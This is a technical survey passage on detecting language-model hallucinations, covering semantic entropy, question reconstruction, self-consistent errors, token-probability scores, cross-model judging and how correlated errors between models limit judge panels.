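Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 six times, 1934 three times and 1930 once. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers are 1934, they form one group and the entropy is zero, even if the bridge opened in 1932, so the method gives this error the lowest possible risk.

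Every answer to a question gets the same score. In the first case, "1930" and "1932" both get 0.90, although only one sample in ten supports 1930. CoCoA, a method that Pawar and colleagues tested, avoids this by multiplying an answer's improbability by its average difference from the samples, but it needs token probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. The five datasets covered trivia, biology, general knowledge, search queries and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. These averages count every wrong answer as an error to find, including those the method was not designed to detect.

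Grouping can fail even when the model's answers are correct. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the exact date, so the answers fell into different groups and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Long answers are harder to compare because they can differ in the order of their facts even when the model has no doubt about them. One biography of a person may begin with family and another with work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was based on the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. These scores ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each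 was likely to be true. Like the factored version of Chain-of-Verification, this method has the model answer narrow questions without the original text in the prompt.

Later results are less favourable. The *BEACON* detector combines 31 measures, including semantic entropy. On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for the best run of the full combination.

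### Changing the question

If something in a question causes a model to make a mistake, asking the question again can cause the same mistake. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, noticed that SelfCheckGPT's samples often contained the same mistake as the answer being tested, so it missed the error. Their method reconstructs the question from the answer. The target model first answers a new question, using a prompt that contains a few example questions and answers, such as films and their casts. The method then reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, adds the new answer at the end, and has a model write the matching question five times. An embedding model turns the five questions and the original into vectors so that their similarity can be measured. If the average similarity to the original is below 0.91, the method flags the answer.

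If a model gives the wrong cast for *Jumanji*, for example, reconstructing the question from those names should lead to a different film. But the gain over plain sampling, as in SelfCheckGPT, was uneven. When Llama-2 7B both listed film casts and did the reconstruction, the AUROC was 0.823, against 0.820 for SelfCheckGPT. On a task about books, it was lower than SelfCheckGPT's, at 0.761 against 0.784. GPT-3 gained more from checking itself this way, with an AUROC of 0.817 on the film task, against 0.782 for SelfCheckGPT. Llama-2 7B's best film result, an AUROC of 0.874 and a balanced accuracy of 81%, came from using three models for the reconstruction.

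The labels in the film task were also strict. Yehuda and colleagues counted 87% of Llama-2 7B's answers as hallucinations, but they applied that label to any list that overlapped with the reference cast by less than 80%. The reference for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a list of ten correct names would still count as a hallucination.

Checking an answer by reconstructing the question from it can fail in several ways. Many questions can share an answer, so a model given the correct answer "Canberra" may produce a question about Australia's parliament instead of its capital. A model can also make the same false association in both directions and recover the original question from a wrong answer. A small error may also leave the question easy to recover, as when a cast list is right except for one extra actor.

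Another variation takes less compute because it needs only one more answer. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) ask the question a second time but start the model's answer with "I am not sure but it could be". A small classifier then scores how strongly the two answers contradict each other. In one example, the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case was born in 1813, but GPT-3 first gave the year as 1839 and then, with the uncertain opening, as 1845.

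On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, GPT-3 kept 88% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones under the doubtful opening. On a set of Google search questions, it kept 90% of its right answers and 43% of its wrong ones. The method had an AUROC of 0.741 on the search questions, compared with 0.681 for SelfCheckGPT with eight samples and 0.638 for semantic entropy. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.727, slightly below SelfCheckGPT's 0.730.

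The method may not depend on expressing doubt. Joo and colleagues also tried the opening "It must be", which expresses certainty, and on HotpotQA it did better than the doubtful opening, with an AUROC of 0.746. Almost any change to the prompt may be enough to change an answer that the model only weakly favors. Neither opening changes an answer that the model strongly favors, and the wrong answers that GPT-3 kept were hard to distinguish from the right ones by how much their probability changed.

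### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested how well several methods separate right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that vary between samples. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, first for varying errors and then for self-consistent ones.

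| Target model | Semantic entropy | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.923 → 0.522 | 0.846 → 0.624 | 0.802 → 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.912 → 0.445 | 0.715 → 0.536 | 0.837 → 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.907 → 0.443 | 0.648 → 0.493 | 0.852 → 0.705 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.909 → 0.449 | 0.861 → 0.628 | 0.855 → 0.750 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because their entropy is near zero and right answers can only match or exceed it. P(True) was worse than semantic entropy at detecting varying errors but much better at detecting repeated ones, so a self-check can catch some mistakes that resampling can't. On SciQ, a set of science questions, P(True) did less well on repeated errors, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66.

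Repeated errors also make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing samples therefore catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, which limits how well any method of this kind can do. The exact counts depend on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. At a higher temperature, some of the repeated errors would have varied.

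In long answers, one error can make the next more consistent across samples. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked claims by four Qwen3 models against the web and compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabricated claims that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. This is probably because a model's output depends on what it has already written. Once it has written that someone studied in Vienna, the university it names there is likely to vary less. A detector with a fixed threshold would miss more of these later fabrications, though its ranking of claims would suffer less if entropy also fell for true claims.

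### What token probabilities recover

Pawar and colleagues measured how often newer models repeat themselves in this way. They took ten samples per question at temperature 1 from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven datasets that included general questions, financial texts and handwritten cheques. Among the questions with hallucinated answers, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial news. Standard semantic entropy is zero for every question whose samples form one group.

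Some of this apparent agreement may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two summaries that differ in one number can have almost identical embeddings. When they used a version of entropy that accounts for small differences in similarity instead of sorting answers into groups, GPT-5.4's AUROC on the financial summaries rose from 0.492 to 0.750. But GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.504 to 0.468, so finer comparison does not always help.

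Ten samples also can't always distinguish a probable answer from a nearly certain one. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will contain that year about 35% of the time, and the entropy will be zero, as it almost always would be at a probability of 0.999. Token probabilities show the difference. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score takes the entropy among the most probable candidates for each token, averages it over all ten answers, and adds the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities.

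When all samples fell into one group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where models answer from a short text. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median for correct ones. An uninformative score would put about 50% there, so TopK ranged from quite useful to useless.

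The next table covers all questions, whether or not the samples agreed. Each cell lists the AUROC of standard semantic entropy first, then that of TopK.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.522 / 0.621 | 0.523 / 0.767 | 0.503 / 0.725 | 0.515 / 0.584 |
| AmbigQA | 0.634 / 0.589 | 0.706 / 0.682 | 0.628 / 0.633 | 0.503 / 0.593 |
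| HotpotQA | 0.540 / 0.687 | 0.579 / 0.706 | 0.624 / 0.703 | 0.555 / 0.650 |
| SQuAD | 0.442 / 0.457 | 0.562 / 0.583 | 0.481 / 0.736 | 0.523 / 0.541 |
| Financial summaries | 0.500 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.440 | 0.492 / 0.562 | 0.487 / 0.416 |

Token probabilities helped most on the finance and law questions, where an answer often depends on one date or amount. In one case the model answered December 15, 2021 instead of December 15, 2022. Token probabilities helped least on the financial summaries, whose source texts contain similar names and figures by design. Models mixed these up fluently and assigned high probability to the mistakes, so the errors were hard to detect with either signal. Small differences in the table mean little, because no dataset has more than 200 questions. In another run with GPT-4.1-mini, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries was 0.611 instead of 0.309.

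Raising the temperature to make the answers vary more did not reliably help. Pawar and colleagues tested this with a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that combines token probabilities with measures of agreement. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA. At the standard temperature, versions of the classifier came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20. The classifier needs labelled answers from the same kind of task and a target model that still returns token probabilities.

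## What does a second model add?

Repeated sampling misses an error that a model makes every time, but a different model may not make the same error. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. Mixtral-8x7B, which the paper treats as the weaker model, named Rea all ten times. Llama's answers look fairly reliable when compared only with each other, but almost all of them conflict with Mixtral's.

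When two models give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. If Mixtral had been the target and Llama the second model, the same comparison would have flagged Mixtral's correct answers. How useful a second model is therefore depends on how often it is right when the target is wrong, and it doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

### Four ways to use a second model

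The simplest way is to have the second model judge the answer, using the same yes-or-no, P(True) or confidence prompts as a self-check.

The second model can also answer the question, so that a program can compare the two models' answers. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines this with rephrased questions. In one example, the target model repeatedly denied that 3691 is a prime number, but said it was prime when asked whether only 1 and 3691 divide it. A second model answered correctly under every wording. SAC3's risk score adds up how often the original answer conflicts with the target's answers to the rephrased questions and with the second model's answers to all versions of the question. On two sets of open questions, its AUROCs were 0.880 and 0.772, which were 0.138 and 0.067 higher than for sample consistency alone.

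A third option is cross-examination, in which an examiner model questions the model that made a claim, asks follow-up questions if necessary, and then gives a verdict. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested this method. When a model claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, the examiner asked who the god of marriage is. The model answered Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the claim. The method caught over 70% of false claims, and over 80% of its rejections were correct. But the paper often used one model in both roles, so much of this success comes from the extra questions, as in Chain-of-Verification, rather than from a second model.

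Finally, the second model can simply read the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, record the probability p_t that the second model assigns to each of the answer's T tokens, and compute

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

The perplexity of a one-token answer is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that token. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the US entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. If the second model gave "1942" a probability of 0.02, the perplexity would be 50. An answer with a probability of 0.8 would have a perplexity of 1.25. The method needs token probabilities from the second model but not the first. However, a correct answer in unusual wording also gets a high perplexity.

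Gorbett and Jana compared three of these approaches using open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives mean AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the target. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
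| P(True) from the second model | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 | Second model reads the answer |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 | Second model reads the answer |
| Agreement with the second model's answer | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 | Second model writes an answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 | Target writes ten answers |

Comparing answers worked best on GSM8K, probably because a stronger model can often solve the problem, which makes a wrong number easy to spot. On TriviaQA, using the target's own samples worked slightly better than any check by a second model.

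P(True) was close to guessing, but some small judges do better. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) got AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using a similar prompt with Qwen3-8B as the judge. Qwen3-8B is a newer model, and the answers it judged were typically a paragraph long, which gave it more to check than a bare answer would.

### How much one model's samples can reveal

A second model would be unnecessary if a better formula could get the same information from the target's own samples. Xue and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers per question at temperature 1. A small classifier then scored every pair of answers from 0 to 1 for how far one implies the other. The scores form a 10 × 10 matrix, P_self. Semantic entropy and similar methods are different formulas for turning this matrix into one risk score. The simplest formula is the average disagreement:

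D_self = 1 − mean(P_self)

In the song example, suppose the classifier gives 1 to every pair that names the same singer and 0 to every other pair. The nine Brooks answers form 81 pairs that score 1, and the Rea answer paired with itself adds one more, so D_self is 1 − 82/100 = 0.18. With the classifier's actual scores, it was 0.183.

To estimate the best possible result, Xue and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which can learn a wide range of formulas, to predict hallucinations from the matrix. They tested it on separately drawn examples. For three target models and two datasets, the best existing method nearly matched the network's AUROC, so a more sophisticated formula would probably add little.

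This ceiling applies only to methods that use agreement between sampled texts. Pawar and colleagues found that token probabilities carry information that the matrix lacks. The network may also not have found the best formula, in which case the true ceiling is somewhat higher.

Xue and colleagues then sampled ten answers from a second model and scored each of the target's answers against each of the second model's. This gives another matrix, P_cross, and its average disagreement, D_cross. In the song example, only Llama's one Rea answer agrees with Mixtral's ten, so D_cross would be 1 − 10/100 = 0.90. The actual figure was 0.922. The mean of P_cross is a rough estimate of the share of the target's answers that are right, and would equal that share if the second model were always right.

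A network trained on both matrices had a clearly higher AUROC than one trained on P_self alone. A weighted average did nearly as well:

risk = (1 − λ) · D_self + λ · D_cross

With λ = 0.5, the song question gets a risk of about 0.55, three times its D_self. The best λ depends on the pair of models, so an operator needs labelled answers to choose it.

### Calling the second model only when needed

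Comparing answers can be expensive. If the target has 7 billion parameters and the second model has 70 billion, ten answers from the second model take about ten times as much computing as ten from the target. Xue and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage algorithm that calls the second model for only some questions:

1. Sample ten answers from the target and compute D_self.
2. If D_self is below a threshold t₁, pass the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag the answer.
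3. If D_self lies between the two, sample ten answers from the second model. Flag the answer if D_cross is above a third threshold, t₂.

The operator decides what share of questions should reach step 3 and uses labelled questions to set the thresholds. Thresholds chosen on one set of 400 questions worked almost as well on different questions from the same dataset.

The tests paired each of five models with each of the others, and the algorithm did better than sample consistency alone in all 20 combinations of target and second model. The next table shows the average results with Llama-3-70B as the second model. Its last three columns give the share of questions that must reach step 3 to achieve a given part of the largest gain. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches.

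| Dataset | Largest gain in AUROC | 70% of gain | 90% of gain | 95% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

An operator who wants 95% of the gain can skip only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. Skipping more than half still leaves 70% of the gain. Choosing a second model that needs less compute can save more. Mixtral gave the best results on very small compute budgets because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

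Even a weaker second model helped. When Llama-2-13B checked Llama-3-70B, the AUROC first rose and then fell as more questions reached step 3. A weak model's disagreement is often its own mistake, so such a model probably helps more where the target model is already unreliable. With a stronger second model, more calls always helped.

Whether the second model's strength matters also depends on the task. In Gorbett and Jana's tests of cross-model perplexity on MMLU, the accuracy gap between the models made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size from different developers. On TriviaQA, pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one, which may be because models of similar ability are missing the same facts. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.42, while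 the entropy of Mistral's own token probabilities reached 0.847.

### Are consistent answers safe to pass?

The two-stage algorithm passes the most consistent answers without checking them with a second model. In the song example, D_self was 0.183, so the algorithm would pass the wrong answer if t₁ were 0.2. Lowering t₁ to 0.1 would send the question to Mixtral, and the algorithm would probably catch the error.

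In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) argue that other models help most with these consistent answers. They compare the target with several models and split the disagreement into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the disagreement among the target's own answers, as in D_self. Epistemic uncertainty is the target's average disagreement with the other models minus the aleatoric part. For the song, with Mixtral as the only other model, epistemic uncertainty would be 0.922 − 0.183 = 0.739.

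Their risk score is the sum of the two parts. The aleatoric part cancels out, which leaves the average disagreement with the other models. The score is therefore like Xue and colleagues' weighted average with λ = 1, but it compares the first model with more than one other model.

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled questions from their datasets and sorted them by how consistent the target model's answers were. In the most consistent third, epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and this difference was also clear among the most consistent 5% of answers. Epistemic uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones less well in the other two thirds.

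The two papers recommend different rules, but their results conflict less than their rules. Xue and colleagues had to send 72% to 86.5% of questions to the second model to get 95% of the gain, which suggests that it is safe to skip the second model for only a few questions. An operator who can afford it should have the second model check consistent answers too, especially where a confident error would be harmful.

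Using several models helps even when the total number of answers stays the same. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from the target with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using five models raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on a set of conversational questions and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

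Gains in AUROC can also look larger than their practical effect. If an operator used the combined score to reject the riskiest 20% of answers on HotpotQA, 69.2% of the remaining answers would be correct, compared with 66.2% using sample consistency alone. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On TruthfulQA, the combined score did worse, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%.

Comparing models' answers works best when a question has one right answer that models word similarly. It works poorly on summaries because two good summaries can differ a lot.

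*CoE* (2026) applies a similar split to a group of models. It combines their average semantic entropy with a measure of how far each model's answers diverge from the group's pooled answers. If two equally weighted models each repeat one answer but contradict each other, both entropies are zero and the divergence is ln 2 (about 0.69). An operator can tell from the score that the group is divided, but needs other evidence to decide which model to trust.

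### Does a model have private knowledge of its own errors?

A self-check would have an advantage over any second model if the target had information about its answers that no other model could obtain, such as how easily it recalled a fact. Researchers call this privileged knowledge. Xiao and colleagues tested for it by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of the two models would answer MMLU questions correctly.

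When the predictors saw only the question, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence by themselves because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, and always predicting a right answer would be about as accurate. The AUROCs are more informative and were also nearly equal, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen.

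When the predictors were also given Llama's answers, Qwen did clearly better than Llama, with an accuracy of 84.4% against 80.7% and an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen is stronger on MMLU, so it gets the right answer more often. It was even better at separating right answers from wrong ones when judging Llama's answers than when judging its own (AUROC 0.838).

Because training might have hidden some privileged knowledge, Xiao and colleagues also tested five models as judges without training them. The table gives the AUROC for each combination, with self-checks in bold.

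| Target | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Llama3.1-8B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Gemma3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

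Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, although it did worst on its own. Mistral was the only model that judged its own answers better than those of any other model, but the other four judges were all better than Mistral at judging Mistral's answers. For most models, replacing the self-check with a better judge would catch more errors.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can hide privileged knowledge. In their experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A predictor can therefore do well by estimating whether its own model would succeed, even with no information about the target. To remove this shortcut, they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

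Researchers trained probes on the models' activations for the question alone. Across all questions, probes on the target model had no consistent advantage over probes on another model. On the questions where the models differed, probes on the target model did better for factual questions but not for mathematics. This makes sense if models store different facts but find the same mathematics problems hard.

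The advantage was small. When the test included a 32-billion-parameter model as an extra source of predictions, probes on the three smaller targets raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions. The percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report imply AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.58 for these probes. A target may therefore have some private information about its factual errors, but these probes recovered little of it. A self-check that uses only text may recover even less.

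Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations of its answers than from a different model's explanations, even a stronger model's. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted their behaviour less well (correlation of 0.19) than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same record (0.28). Neither result directly concerns factual errors, since a model could predict its answer perfectly without knowing whether that answer is true.

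### Learning from other models' mistakes

If judging doesn't depend much on private knowledge, one judge can learn from the mistakes of many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, answers from eight models, and labels showing which answers were right. They call the result a generalized correctness model. It reads an answer once and gives a probability that the answer is correct, without generating any text.

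A general judge trained on answers from eight models had an AUROC of 0.849 on answers by Llama3-70B, a much larger model, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Much of this gap comes from training, since Qwen3-8B reached 0.803 after training on Llama3-70B's answers alone. Across all eight models, the general judge had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for judges trained on one model each. The general judge also had eight times as many training examples, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

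Xiao and colleagues tested what the judge relies on by training versions that saw less of each answer. When predicting Llama3.1-8B's correctness, the judge was right 72.0% of the time from the question alone, 78.9% when it also saw the letter of the chosen option, and 82.0% when it saw the full response. The judge therefore uses its own knowledge of the subject, and the wording and reasoning of an answer also help.

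The judge also worked on models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.643 for the model's own P(True). For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.877 and 0.861, so the judge adds little when a model already judges itself well.

Moving to another dataset was harder because the judge's calibration worsened. On TriviaQA, the judge trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. An operator who needs reliable probabilities should therefore label some answers from the new task first.

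## What happens when both models make the same mistake?

A second model can't expose an error that it also makes. If the target writes that a bridge opened in 1934 and the judge has learned the same wrong year, the judge accepts the answer and the operator sees no warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the term "false agreement" in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for cases where two models accept the same false claim.

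Take a set of claims that are all false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share that both models accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the target accepts 20% of false claims, the judge accepts 10%, and the correlation is 0.3. The first term is 2% and the second is 0.3 × 0.12 = 3.6%, so both models accept 5.6% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the judge accepts 100, and the target also accepts 56 of those. The models disagree on the other 44, so disagreement exposes 44% of the judge's errors, compared with 80% if the errors were independent.

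An operator checking the target's answers needs to know how often the judge accepts false claims that the target also accepts. The target accepts 200 of the 1,000 claims, and the judge accepts 56 of those, or 28%, compared with 10% of false claims in general. A miss rate measured on other text can therefore greatly understate how many of a particular target's errors a judge will miss.

The formula covers only false claims, so a fair comparison also holds constant how many claims each judge accepts.

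### How much error do models share?

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement between pairs of models, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and questions about a passage. Both models in a pair judged the same ready-made claims, so the results may understate how often a judge shares the target's mistakes when it reads the target's own answers.

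The researchers took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and from a probe trained on its activations. At the usual threshold of 0.5, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because many models answer "Yes" too often. The table shows how much of this joint acceptance remained after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

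| Source of the verdicts | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Probes reduced false agreement because they made fewer errors. The errors they did make were at least as correlated as those in the outputs.

Operators often choose a judge from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. With the probes in the table, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise was probably a side effect of the sample, because two families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two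 models, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families.

Individual pairs differed far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the least correlated pair could even do harm. On the simple facts, the models in that pair were less accurate, so their false agreement rate was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

Gorbett and colleagues used only probes to compare model families, but text verdicts provide similar evidence. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

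### Proving shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also give a lower bound that needs no labels, which they call the consistency floor. The operator pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72", so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the operator can count it without knowing which claim is false.

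Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their verdicts look the same as agreement on the truth, and no consistency check can find the error.

After adjustment for the tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in models' outputs, depending on the dataset. The floor is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves, since nearly all their shared errors are consistent ones. It also requires pairs of statements that cannot both be true. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in the 1930s" can both be true, so a model that accepts both has not contradicted itself.

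The floor gives a rate but doesn't identify the remaining errors. One way to look for them is to rank the claims both models accepted by how close the less confident model came to rejecting each one, and review the closest first. When this ranking used the models' output probabilities, its average AUROCs were only 0.53 to 0.69 on four datasets.

### Why do models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which covers 349 models and has more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

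In a regression on Helm, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The rate was about 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure therefore divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy were more similar to comparable models from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on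 harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects closed-book judging, with nine judges marking answers by 39 models as right or wrong without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). For every judge, models whose errors were more like the judge's own got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A judge that makes the same mistake as another model would naturally accept that model's wrong answer, though these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

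Gaps in training data probably cause some shared hallucinations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that referred to things that don't exist in the programming language Rust. Of the invented modules, 55% appeared in code from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. Tempting wrong answers are another likely cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

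If the answer key is wrong, two models that are right will appear to make the same mistake, so some shared errors may be errors in the key. Key errors were not the main cause of shared error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

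A second model would be especially useful for catching errors that the first model repeats in every sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an exploratory check in which these confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance predicts. A second model will therefore catch fewer of them than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

Two models' errors can be correlated even when few of them overlap. In the worked example above, the two models share 56 of the 244 errors that at least one of them makes, an overlap of 23%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found similarly low overlap when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against lists of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding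 tasks, but these figures don't establish that the models' errors were independent.

### How much does a panel of judges add?

If two judges can share an error, an operator might add more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to judging with evidence. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

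effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

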